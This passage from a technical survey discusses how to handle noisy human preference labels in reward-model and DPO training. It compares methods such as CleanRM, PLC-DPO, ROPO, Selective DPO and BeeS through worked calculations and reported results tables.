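A small set of trusted labels can also anchor training, and it requires only judgement. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set to estimate how likely each of the other labels is to be wrong. It keeps every label and adjusts how much each one affects the loss, so it is not sample selection. It uses ratings of single responses as good or bad, and leaves preference pairs to future work.

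The method first trains a small network to estimate two error rates for each response: μ, the chance that a rater marks it bad when it is good, and ν, the chance of the opposite mistake. With a good rating written as 1 and a bad one as 0, the corrected rating is

(rating − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

Suppose 10 per cent of good responses are rated bad (μ) and 30 per cent of bad responses are rated good (ν). The correction then changes a good rating to 1.17 and a bad one to −0.5. A truly good response receives a good rating 90 per cent of the time, so its corrected rating averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. For a truly bad response, the average is 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0. The correction is therefore right on average if the error rates are accurate.

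To learn those error rates, the network matches the corrected ratings to trusted ones with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch is larger when the texts differ in meaning or the ratings disagree. This pushes responses similar to trusted ones towards similar ratings. The reward model then trains on all the ratings, using a loss that applies the same correction. This removes the feedback loop because the reward model's loss never determines which labels count, but a poor estimate of the error rates would still distort its training.

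Pan and colleagues set aside 5 per cent of the correct training labels as the trusted set and corrupted the rest at error rates that varied by response. HelpSteer has about 37,000 rated responses, so 5 per cent would be up to 1,850 trusted labels, several times a typical query budget in simulated control. The results below are R² scores, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

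| Method | Trusted labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Co-teaching | No | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM had the best R² on all three datasets, though several methods had a lower average absolute error. Co-teaching gained little on two of the datasets. One likely reason is that the label errors depended on the response, so both networks could learn the same errors.

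SelectiveRM, the earlier method from Pan and colleagues that discards ratings inconsistent with those of similar responses, came close to the best results without using any trusted labels. Six other methods that used the trusted set scored below it on every dataset, so trusted labels alone are not enough. Estimating a separate error rate for each response mattered most in CleanRM. When CleanRM used a single rate for the whole dataset, its score on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100.

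The better reward model also produced a safer language model. Pan and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, after reinforcement learning. The share of responses judged safe was 79 per cent with CleanRM, 75 per cent with TrainRef and 67 per cent with no defence.

A smaller trusted set may be enough. On UltraFeedback with 20 per cent noise, CleanRM's score stayed above 0.47 with a fifth of the trusted labels. If the dataset had roughly 98,000 responses, as in Pan and colleagues' SelectiveRM study, that fifth is still about 1,000 labels.

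A budget of 500 queries limits trusted labels to simpler uses. Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5 per cent of the data to estimate the noise rate. For 500 labels that is 25 pairs, which gives a margin of error of 18 percentage points if the noise rate is 30 per cent.

Trusted pairs can also go straight into training, exempt from the filter. In the walking example, two trusted striding labels per round would balance the two flips, and a third would make the model favour striding. This works only if the trusted pairs cover the behaviour the model misjudges. Because the agent's behaviour changes during online learning, some trusted labels have to come later in training.

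## What to do with the rejected pairs

Each rejected pair has already used a query, so discarding it wastes part of the budget. A training program can instead reverse the label or treat the pair as a tie, neither of which takes extra resources. Generating new responses or getting better labels takes more resources, usually including further queries.

| Choice | Extra cost | When it beats discarding |
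|---|---|---|
| Reverse the label | None | The label is very probably wrong |
| Treat the pair as a tie | None | The model is more confident about the pair than people would be |
| Generate new responses to the same prompt | The responses and one query | The prompt is good but both responses are poor or nearly equal |
| Get a better label | One or more queries | The preference is clear enough for the new judge to be reliable |

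### Reversing the label

Suppose a filter rejects 100 labels, and a share w of them is wrong. Reversing them all gives 100w right labels and 100(1 − w) wrong ones. The right labels then outnumber the wrong ones by 100(2w − 1), which is positive only if more than half of the rejected labels were wrong.

Even when the surplus is positive, reversing the rejected labels may not be worthwhile, because the reversed labels can raise the noise rate of the whole training set. The last three columns give the value of that set in clean labels, n(1 − 2ε)², for each way of treating the 100 rejected pairs.

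| Rejected labels that are wrong | Surplus after reversal | Value if left as they are | Value if discarded | Value if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −20 | 231 | 256 | 180 |
| 60% | +20 | 180 | 256 | 231 |
| 90% | +80 | 115 | 256 | 320 |

Reversing the group in which 60 per cent of labels are wrong adds more right labels than wrong ones, but it lowers the value of the set because the noise rate rises from 10 to 16 per cent. In this example, reversing the rejected labels is better than discarding them only if at least 69 per cent of them are wrong. Giving the reversed labels a suitably small weight in training lowers this threshold to 50 per cent, but the 60 per cent group then adds the equivalent of only four clean labels. RIME reverses a label only when the model gives it a probability below 1 in 1,000, which is well beyond both thresholds if the model's probabilities are accurate.

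In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared removing suspect pairs with reversing their labels on real preference data. They flagged pairs in five ways on each of four datasets, trained Llama-3-8B with DPO after each treatment, and scored its answers with a separate reward model. Removal gave the higher average score in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The table shows the results of flagging a label when more than half of six public reward models contradicted it.

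| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspects removed | Suspects reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged pairs from HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Answers to such prompts tend to be generic or made up, so a label preferring either answer is of little use for training. Some of the flagged labels were correct.

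Reversal did relatively better under a stricter rule that flagged a label only if all six reward models contradicted it. It beat removal on two datasets and lost on the other two. This fits the calculation, because unanimous disagreement is stronger evidence of a flip. On PKU-SafeRLHF, both treatments scored only about 3.2 under this rule, so reversal may not be the only reason for the low score in the table.

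### Treating the pair as a tie

A tie label sets the target at 50/50. If the model gives one item a probability P of being preferred, the label pulls the score gap towards zero with a strength of |P − 0.5|.

Suppose people would split 55/45 on a pair, but the model has memorised its label and predicts a 90 per cent preference for the labelled response. Relabelling the pair as a tie corrects the overconfidence, while discarding the pair leaves it in place. If people would instead split 95/5, a tie label would make a good prediction worse, and it would be inaccurate even if the original label was wrong.

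When the model already predicts about 50 per cent, a tie label has little immediate effect. It mainly keeps the prediction from moving away from 50 per cent later in training, which is useful if the two responses are close in quality and harmful if the model has not yet learned which is better.

### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

A program can apply more than one treatment to the same pair. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) divides each pair's training weight among three possibilities: the label is clean, the label is flipped, or the pair has no clear winner. It bases the division on the margin m, which is the DPO score of the response labeled as preferred minus the score of the other.

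PLC-DPO first compares the margin with those of other recent pairs:

z = (m − running average) / running standard deviation.

It then gives each possibility a score:

clean: ln(a_clean) + z/0.55

flipped: ln(a_flip) − z/0.55

tied: ln(a_tie) − |z|/1.15

The three values of a are fixed starting weights, and 0.55 and 1.15 are the default settings. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum turns them into weights q that add up to 1. The corrected loss is

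q_clean × (−ln σ(m)) + q_flip × (−ln σ(−m)) + q_tie × ln(1 + exp(|m|)).

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, the second is the same loss with the label reversed, and the third pushes the margin towards zero. PLC-DPO treats the weights as constants in each update, so the model cannot lower its loss by reclassifying a pair.

The final loss mixes the corrected loss with ordinary DPO:

(1 − γC) × DPO loss + γC × corrected loss.

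C measures how concentrated the weights are. It is 0 when all three weights are equal and 1 when one possibility has all the weight. The overall strength γ is zero for the first 7 per cent of training and then rises to 0.85.

With equal starting weights, a pair two standard deviations below the average margin gets a flip weight of 99.5 per cent. At full strength, about 84 per cent of its loss uses the reversed label and 16 per cent the original. A pair with an average margin gets three equal weights, and the model trains on it with ordinary DPO. The tie weight cannot exceed one third in this setting, so it only moderates the other two.

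PLC-DPO risks training against labels that the model rates as probably correct, because z compares a pair's margin with the average margin rather than with zero. Suppose the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A pair with a margin of 0.5 then has z = −1 and a flip weight of 91 per cent, so PLC-DPO would train mostly against its label, even though the model gives that label a 62 per cent chance of being right.

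### How well PLC-DPO works

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO and five other robust methods with ordinary DPO, using a reward model as the judge in most tests. Across 57 combinations of training data, base model and test set, PLC-DPO won 60.5 per cent of comparisons with DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5 per cent. PLC-DPO did better than DPO on two of the four datasets and only matched it on the other two, Nectar and ORPO-mix, which were already fairly clean.

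It pulled ahead on those datasets once the researchers flipped some of the labels. ROPO, which combines filtering with its modified loss, is a useful comparison. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the same labels, averaged over three test sets.

| Training data | Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 |
| Nectar | ROPO | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 |
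| ORPO-mix | PLC-DPO | 50.9 | 60.5 | 69.5 |
| ORPO-mix | ROPO | 50.3 | 62.0 | 68.7 |

With many flipped labels, PLC-DPO and ROPO are about equally good, so reversing labels added little over ROPO. PLC-DPO's clearest advantage over ROPO is on the original Nectar labels, where ROPO did much worse than DPO. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, PLC-DPO's lead on one test set, AlpacaEval 2, shrank from 2.4 points to 0.3.

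Cho and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, averaging the results over four test sets. The full version won 59.0 per cent of comparisons with DPO. Without the flip option it won 51.6 per cent, and without the tie option 57.6. A version that gave doubtful pairs less weight but never corrected them won 53.4 per cent. These figures favour flipping doubtful pairs over giving them less weight, but they come from single runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on test sets chosen because they showed the clearest differences.

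The flip weights identify random flips moderately well. With 20 per cent of labels flipped at random, a flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unaltered one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With the same share of labels flipped on hard pairs instead, the figure was 49 per cent.

The evidence for the tie option is weaker. PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO rose from 58.3 to 68.5 per cent when pairs of equally good responses replaced 30 per cent of the training pairs. But when a model trained on the original data scored those tied pairs, their average tie weight was 0.094, hardly more than the 0.084 for the other pairs. The flip weight differed more, at 0.194 for the tied pairs and 0.127 for the others. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the flip option, which weakens the arbitrary preference in each tied pair.

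PLC-DPO takes its margins from the model it is training, so it could reinforce that model's mistakes. A longer initial DPO phase seems to help. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, extending that phase from 7 to 30 per cent of training raised the average win rate from 71.0 to 73.6. On very small datasets, Cho and colleagues expect the weights to stay nearly equal and the method to behave like ordinary DPO.

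### New responses to the same prompt

Relabelling cannot fix a pair in which both responses are bad. Yeh and Li found such pairs in HH-RLHF, with both answers suggesting harmful behaviour. If the prompt is sound, a language model can write two new responses for a labeller to compare. ROPO uses a version of this idea.

The label is the main expense. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a price of $0.67 for one human preference label and reports paying $0.0011 for one from GPT-4o. Generating two new responses to a rejected pair's prompt costs little next to a human label, so this choice amounts to buying a new query with an old prompt. That makes sense when good prompts are scarce, as in a specialised field. In simulated control, the equivalent is drawing two other clips from the agent's stored experience, at almost no expense.

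### Machine labels with a reliable judge in reserve

At the prices above, a language model could relabel about 600 pairs for the cost of one human label. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels to guide such relabelling. They tested a reward model on human-verified pairs. For each pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar unverified pairs, which several language models then relabelled with human-labelled examples in their prompts.

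PrefVLM and its successor ROVED, the two robot-arm methods from Ghosh and colleagues, use an oracle, meaning a person or a stronger model, only for some of the rejected pairs. An embedding model first labels each pair by favouring the clip whose camera images better match the written task description. The program then accepts or reverses these labels using RIME's two loss thresholds, and pairs whose loss falls between the thresholds may go to the oracle.

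The middle band covers much more than close calls. If the lower threshold is 0.71, the value RIME's threshold settled at on Button Press, the band contains every machine label to which the reward model assigns a probability between 0.1 and 49 per cent. The oracle therefore mostly labels pairs that the reward model and the embedding model rank differently.

Its answers also improve the embedding model through two small trainable layers. These layers also learn to predict the robot's action from the images before and after it, a task that needs no labels. When Ghosh and colleagues removed this task, success rates rose at first and then fell as the robot's behaviour changed.

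The human oracle is essential. In the PrefVLM study, filtering machine labels without any human labels brought no significant improvement. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the reward model learned from bad labels and the filter then amplified the model's errors, a feedback loop that affects any model that selects its own training labels.

Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on opening and closing a door, a drawer and a window, pressing a button, and sweeping an object into a target area. ROVED used 50 to 80 per cent fewer oracle labels than PEBBLE, with the largest saving on opening the drawer. SURF and a similar method, MRN, did worse than ROVED on every task when given the same number of oracle labels. The embedding models failed when used alone as rewards. In another test, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle, ROVED with 10,000 queries did at least as well as an existing method with 20,000.

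The saving of 50 to 80 per cent counts only oracle labels and leaves out several other costs:

- Each run uses 30,000 labels in total, and the embedding model supplies those that the oracle does not. They are cheap, at under 0.009 seconds each against about five seconds for a Gemini query, but they require camera images and computation to adapt the embedding model.
- To set the oracle budgets, Ghosh and colleagues first ran PEBBLE with between 1,000 and 30,000 labels on the tasks and looked for the smallest number that gave a success rate above 50 per cent. A simulator makes these trials affordable. With human labellers they could cost more than ROVED saves.
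- A further result, a saving of 75 to 90 per cent, applies to a second task that starts with an embedding model adapted on a related one. It leaves out the oracle labels for the first task.

The 250 oracle labels that both methods use before sorting begins would be half of a 500-query budget.

### A second label or a new pair?

Instead of buying a second label for a doubtful pair, the same query could provide a first label for a new one. The classic study of this choice is Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, which dealt with ordinary classification. If labellers are right with probability p and err independently, a majority of three is right with probability

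p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Three votes raise accuracy from 70 to 78 per cent, or from 90 to 97. Whether that is worth two extra labels depends on how much the model would gain from new examples. In one of Sheng and colleagues' tests, where labellers were right 60 per cent of the time and the model already had 100 examples, repeated labels improved the model faster than new examples did. When labellers were right 80 per cent of the time and the model had 50 examples, new examples were better.

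Collecting several labels per example also helps when the examples themselves are expensive. When an unlabelled example cost three times as much as a label and labellers were right 60 per cent of the time, five labels per example worked better than one on 11 of 12 datasets.

Unlabelled preference pairs are usually cheap, which favours labelling new pairs over relabelling rejected ones. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) concluded from an error bound that one label per example is best if examples are free and labellers are right at least 82.5 per cent of the time. In their experiments with large image collections, single labels were still best when labellers were much less accurate. Their method estimates each labeller's reliability by comparing the labels with the model's predictions, and a reward model trained on 500 labels would make those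 estimates less reliable.

The choice can be close, as an example with a small budget shows. Suppose 100 queries remain after the earlier selection, which kept 400 labels, 10 per cent of them wrong, and rejected 100 pairs. An ordinary labeller errs 20 per cent of the time, and each new label on a rejected pair replaces the old one.

| Use of the 100 queries | Labels added | Expected errors among them | Value of the whole set |
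|---|---|---|---|
| None, rejected pairs discarded | 0 | 0 | 256 |
| First labels on new pairs | 100 | 20 | 289 |
| Second labels on rejected pairs, 20% errors | 100 | 20 | 289 |
| Second labels on rejected pairs, 35% errors | 100 | 35 | 245 |
| Three votes each on 33 rejected pairs, 20% errors per vote | 33 | 3 | 277 |
| Expert labels on 33 rejected pairs, 5% errors, three queries each | 33 | 2 | 282 |

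A second label on a rejected pair is as valuable as a label on a new pair if the labeller is equally accurate on both. But rejected pairs are often hard to judge. If the labeller gets more than 31 per cent of the second labels wrong, adding them is worse than discarding the pairs. Asking the expert is better than labelling new pairs only if an expert label costs less than about 2.4 ordinary queries.

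The calculation assumes that every pair is equally informative, but a rejected pair that the model ranks wrongly may be more useful than an average new one. In online learning, however, new pairs show the agent's current behaviour, while a rejected pair may show movements it has since abandoned.

Noisier labellers strengthen the case for relabelling. On a robot-navigation dataset, *ActiveLab* (2023) compared a program that could request repeat labels with one that could only label new examples. The accuracy gap between them grew with the labellers' error rate.

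The choice of which examples get the extra labels also affects accuracy. Sheng and colleagues used labellers who were right 60 per cent of the time. They gave every example three labels, then compared four ways of distributing more. Average accuracy over the 12 datasets was 73.7 per cent when they added labels to each example in turn, 76.4 when they chose examples whose existing labels conflicted or were few, 78.8 when they chose examples the model was uncertain about, and 79.5 when they combined the two criteria.

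The second opinion should preferably come from a different annotator. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) treats repeated judgements by one expert as equivalent to asking several annotators, which would be convenient for a small project. But that holds only if the expert's errors are independent each time, and they aren't if the expert has a consistent bias, such as a taste for longer answers.

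## Selecting from fixed language-model preference datasets

The labels in a fixed dataset are already paid for, so filtering cannot save queries, but it can change how much information each purchased label provides. Suppose human labels cost $0.67 each and a quarter of them are wrong at random. Each label then provides as much information as 0.25 clean labels, so the information in one clean label costs $2.68. A filter that removes two-thirds of the wrong labels and a tenth of the correct ones raises the value of each purchased label to 0.46 clean labels and lowers the cost to $1.45.

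Some selection methods match the results of training on a full dataset with only a tenth of its pairs. This saves training time but not labels, because a pair's score depends on which response is labeled as preferred, so every pair needs a label before selection.

Fixed datasets make selection easier in other ways. They often contain tens of thousands of pairs, so discarding some correct labels does little harm. The pairs also stay the same during training, so a selector can train extra models and score each pair with one that was not trained on it.

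### ROPO: train, filter, resample

ROPO combines the modified loss described earlier with a filter and a way to reuse the prompts of rejected pairs. Liang and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. The language model trains on the current pairs with the modified loss.
2. The program computes the loss of every pair and drops the 20 per cent with the largest losses.
3. For each dropped pair, the model writes several new responses to the same prompt. The program pairs each new response with both original responses and always labels the original as better.
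4. The program adds the candidate pair with the smallest loss to the training set.

The fixed cutoff follows from how Liang and colleagues set up the problem. They give each pair a weight between 0 and 1, fix the sum of the weights and minimise the weighted loss. The best weights are 1 for the pairs with the smallest losses and 0 for the rest. Neither training nor filtering can raise the weighted loss, so alternating between them converges. However, the loss also falls when the model trains on wrong labels and then selects them again, so convergence does not show that the kept labels are right.

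The replacement pairs need no labeller, and a flipped label in the dropped pair does not carry over to them, because either original response can be the winner. But labelling them this way assumes that the original responses are better than the model's own, which becomes doubtful as the model improves, especially if the original response was poor. Choosing the smallest loss also favours pairs that the model already ranks as labelled, from which it has little left to learn.

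### Which stage of ROPO helps most

Liang and colleagues trained two models on three datasets, with 0, 20 or 40 per cent of the labels flipped at random. GPT-4 compared the outputs of models trained on UltraFeedback or Alpaca Comparison with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. For models trained on Reddit summaries, it compared the outputs with the preferred summaries in the dataset. The table gives win rates in per cent.

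| Data | Method | Mistral-7B, 0% | 20% | 40% | Llama-2-7B, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 60.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| UltraFeedback | ROPO | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 66.7 |
| Alpaca Comparison | DPO | 69.8 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 51.1 | 46.1 | 44.7 |
| Alpaca Comparison | ROPO | 75.4 | 76.3 | 74.0 | 55.9 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| Reddit summaries | DPO | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 |
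| Reddit summaries | ROPO | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Artificially flipping 40 per cent of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by 4 to 22 points and ROPO's by at most 3.4. But ROPO was already 16 and 22 points ahead on the Reddit summaries without added flips. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels contain many errors. The modified loss may also suit the task better. After one pass through the unaltered summaries, presumably before any filtering, Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 74 per cent with ROPO and 49 per cent with DPO.

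To separate the stages, Liang and colleagues added them one at a time for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback.

| Version | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60 | 86.21 | 82.67 |
| Modified loss | 89.19 | 87.58 | 86.34 |
| Modified loss and filter | 89.44 | 88.20 | 88.07 |
| Modified loss, filter and resampling | 91.06 | 88.63 | 87.70 |

At 40 per cent noise, the loss added 3.67 points to the win rate and the filter added 1.73, while resampling lowered it by 0.37. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of the method, but the loss added most at both 20 and 40 per cent noise, and resampling added most when there were no added flips. With 805 test prompts, the standard error of a difference between two of these win rates is about 1.7 points, so at 40 per cent noise the gain from the loss is about two standard errors and the gain from the filter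 is about one.

The filter could not have done much more at that noise rate. If 40 of every 100 labels are wrong and the filter drops 20, even a perfect filter leaves 20 wrong labels among 80, or 25 per cent noise, which the loss has to handle. Liang and colleagues found that dropping 20 or 30 per cent of the labels worked better than dropping 10, and they acknowledge that dropping a fixed share can remove too many or too few when the noise rate is unknown.

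### Selective DPO: keeping the easier half

ROPO treats a large loss as a sign of a wrong label. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, offer another explanation: the label may be right and the pair too hard for the model. Their method, Selective DPO, also removes the pairs with the largest losses, but it measures the loss on pairs the scoring model has not trained on:

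1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a model on each with DPO.
2. Use each model to score the half it did not see.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, so that every pair has three scores, and average them.
4. Train the final model on the pairs with the lowest average loss, from easiest to hardest.

Scoring unseen pairs keeps a model from accepting flipped labels that it has memorised, but it requires more computation. Training six models, each on half the data, takes as much computation as three full training runs, and the final run on half the data brings the total to 3.5.

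The researchers tested the method on UltraFeedback, keeping the easier half. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Method | Mistral-7B, length-controlled | Mistral-7B, raw | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
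| DPO, all pairs | 15.1 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| DPO, suspect labels reversed | 15.4 | 13.1 | 19.1 | 15.9 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 24.9 | 25.3 |

Some of the raw gain comes from longer answers, which Gao and colleagues list as a limitation, but the length-controlled gains of 12 and 7 points are still large. Most of the benefit comes from leaving out the hard pairs rather than from the order of the easy ones, since shuffling them worked about as well.

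### Are the hard pairs wrong?

To test whether the hard pairs had wrong labels, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40 per cent and retrained Mistral-7B. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs. They conclude that hard pairs are not necessarily errors.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the test would miss many errors. If 20 per cent of all labels were wrong and all of those were among the hardest 40 per cent, half the labels in that group would be wrong, and reversing every label in the group would leave the number of errors unchanged. The test only rules out that most of the hard labels are wrong. It also used Argilla's 7,000-pair mix, a dataset chosen for its quality, where errors should be rarer than in UltraFeedback.

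A more selective test in the table above reversed the UltraFeedback labels that an external reward model, ArmoRM, flagged as suspect. This raised the length-controlled win rate by less than one point, which fits Yeh and Li's finding that removing suspect pairs usually works better than reversing them.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the drop came from the model forgetting the easy pairs or from the learning rate. Neither mixing random pairs into each batch nor changing the learning rate prevented it.

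Their main evidence that difficulty matters comes from varying the size of the model. On the Argilla data, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 81 per cent for a 14-billion one. This supports the capacity explanation, because the best share might be the same for both models if wrong labels were the only problem. But it doesn't rule out label errors, since a larger model may also rank the pairs better, putting wrong labels closer to the end of the list so that a smaller cut removes them.

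Difficulty seems to be partly a property of the pair. Gao and colleagues trained four models, using ten training subsets per model, and recorded when they reliably learned each of 300 test pairs. The order was much the same every time. A 7-billion-parameter model also benefited from a difficulty ranking made by a 3-billion-parameter model, though less than from its own.

### Keeping the largest margins

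*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pairs with the largest margins. Its method, BeeS, combines an external margin from an existing reward model with an implicit margin from a small language model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. The implicit margin is computed using the DPO score defined earlier.

BeeS converts each margin to a probability that the label is right. It sets a lower and an upper limit, assigns 0 and 1 to margins beyond them and interpolates between them. Two probabilities p₁ and p₂ then combine as

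p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)).

If the two sources give probabilities of 90 and 60 per cent, the combined probability is 93 per cent. If they give 90 and 5 per cent, it is 32 per cent, so a very low probability from one source can keep a pair from being selected. The formula assumes that the sources' errors are independent, given the true preference.

Deng and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 2,000 pairs for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives percentage win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

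| Pairs used | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest external margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External margins near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative external margins | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
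| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

A pair with a large loss can have a margin near zero or a strongly negative one, and the comparison separates these two cases. Pairs with margins near zero were somewhat worse than random pairs in all six comparisons. Pairs with strongly negative margins were much worse, as one would expect if many of their labels were wrong.

The model also learned the unwanted preference in those negative pairs easily. When it trained on these pairs alone, its loss fell as quickly as on the pairs with the largest margins, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that negative pairs exceed the model's capacity.

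On UltraFeedback and the Reddit summaries, 2,000 random pairs did better than the full dataset. It is therefore only weak evidence for a selection rule if the small subset it picks matches the full dataset. A random subset of the same size is a better comparison.

Llama-3-8B trained on 6,000 pairs that BeeS selected from UltraFeedback, a tenth of the dataset, reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 12.3 per cent for random pairs and 17.3 per cent for the full dataset. Selecting by implicit margin alone gave 19.3 per cent, so the external reward model added little. It was more useful on the Reddit summaries, where selecting by implicit margin alone did worse than choosing at random.

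### Keeping the smallest gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite rule. They keep the 10 per cent of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, which they call reward gaps. They compute the margins with a Llama-3 model that has already been through preference training, then train a different model on the selected pairs.

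The argument is that the model learns more from close pairs. If the model ranks a pair the same way as its label, the pair's weight in DPO training is at most 50 per cent, and it approaches this limit as the reward gap shrinks to zero. The labels on close pairs are also the hardest to predict, so they carry the most information.

The argument covers only gaps of zero or more, since Qi and colleagues regard negative gaps as undesirable. But their rule selects the tenth of pairs with the lowest signed gaps, so it takes the most negative first. If the selecting model contradicts more than 10 per cent of the labels, it contradicts the label of every selected pair. This probably happens in UltraFeedback, where an independent reward model contradicted about a quarter of the labels. Such pairs did great harm in Deng and colleagues' experiment.

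Qi and colleagues still found small gains. They trained Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, with DPO and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. They also trained 2-billion-parameter reward models and measured their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Dataset and size | Win rate: selected 10% | Random 10% | All | Accuracy: selected 10% | Random 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
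| SHP, 385,000 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork, 77,000 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback, 61,000 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow, 100,000 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

The selected pairs beat random ones every time, but by only about one point in win rate, which is less than the sampling error for 805 prompts. The reward models gained between 1 and 4 points. Selection also saved time. On Skywork, scoring the pairs and training on a tenth of them took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on all of them.

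One result suggests that the pairs with the very lowest gaps are harmful. On SHP, a collection based on Reddit users' preferences, training on the 10 per cent of pairs with the lowest gaps gave a reward-model accuracy of 70.6 per cent, while training on the lowest 5 per cent gave 62.8 per cent. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the drop, because the smaller subset has about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the 7,700 Skywork pairs that gave 75.9 per cent.

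### Keeping the middle

A later paper, *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), favours neither end of the ranking. It estimates how training on each pair would affect the loss on a separate validation set. This estimate, called an influence score, is the dot product of the pair's gradient and the validation set's gradient. It is high when both gradients push the model in the same direction.

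The researchers sorted 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into three equal groups by this score and continued training two small models on each group:

- With the lowest scores, the loss on test pairs rose and the average margin fell below zero.
- With the highest scores, the average margin grew, but the test loss eventually rose as well. The model was widening the gap on some pairs while getting others wrong.
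- With the middle scores, the test loss fell steadily and the margin grew.

Computing influence scores for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a one-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with two quantities that took five minutes. These are the model's implicit margin and the amount a pair's loss falls when the model trains on the validation set. Their method, LossDiff-IRM, keeps pairs in the middle range on both.

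The main experiments used a fifth of UltraFeedback for validation and selected from the rest. The table gives each model's length-controlled win rate against its own starting version on AlpacaEval prompts.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 | 73.5 |
| Random subset | 75.9 | 64.1 | 76.6 |
| Largest margins by an external reward model | 83.8 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
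| LossDiff-IRM | 87.1 | 71.5 | 85.2 |

The subsets contained 64 per cent of the pairs for the two larger models and 56 per cent for Pythia. Filtering with the external reward model achieved much of the gain over random selection, so a good part of the benefit seems to come from removing low-margin pairs.

Training on only the discarded pairs still produced win rates of 61 per cent for Llama and 58 per cent for Qwen. If most of those labels had been wrong, the models should have become worse than their starting versions. Many of the discarded pairs therefore appear to have been correct but less useful.

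### Why the rules disagree

All four rules have positive results on UltraFeedback. The scores below are length-controlled win rates. They are comparable only within a row, because opponents, judges and training settings differ between rows.

| Method | Pairs kept | Model trained | Selected | Random | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective DPO | Lowest held-out loss, 50% | Llama-3-8B | 24.9 | – | 18.2 |
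| BeeS | Largest combined margins, 10% | Llama-3-8B | 19.5 | 12.3 | 17.3 |
| Qi and colleagues | Smallest signed gaps, 10% | Tulu 3, 8B | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
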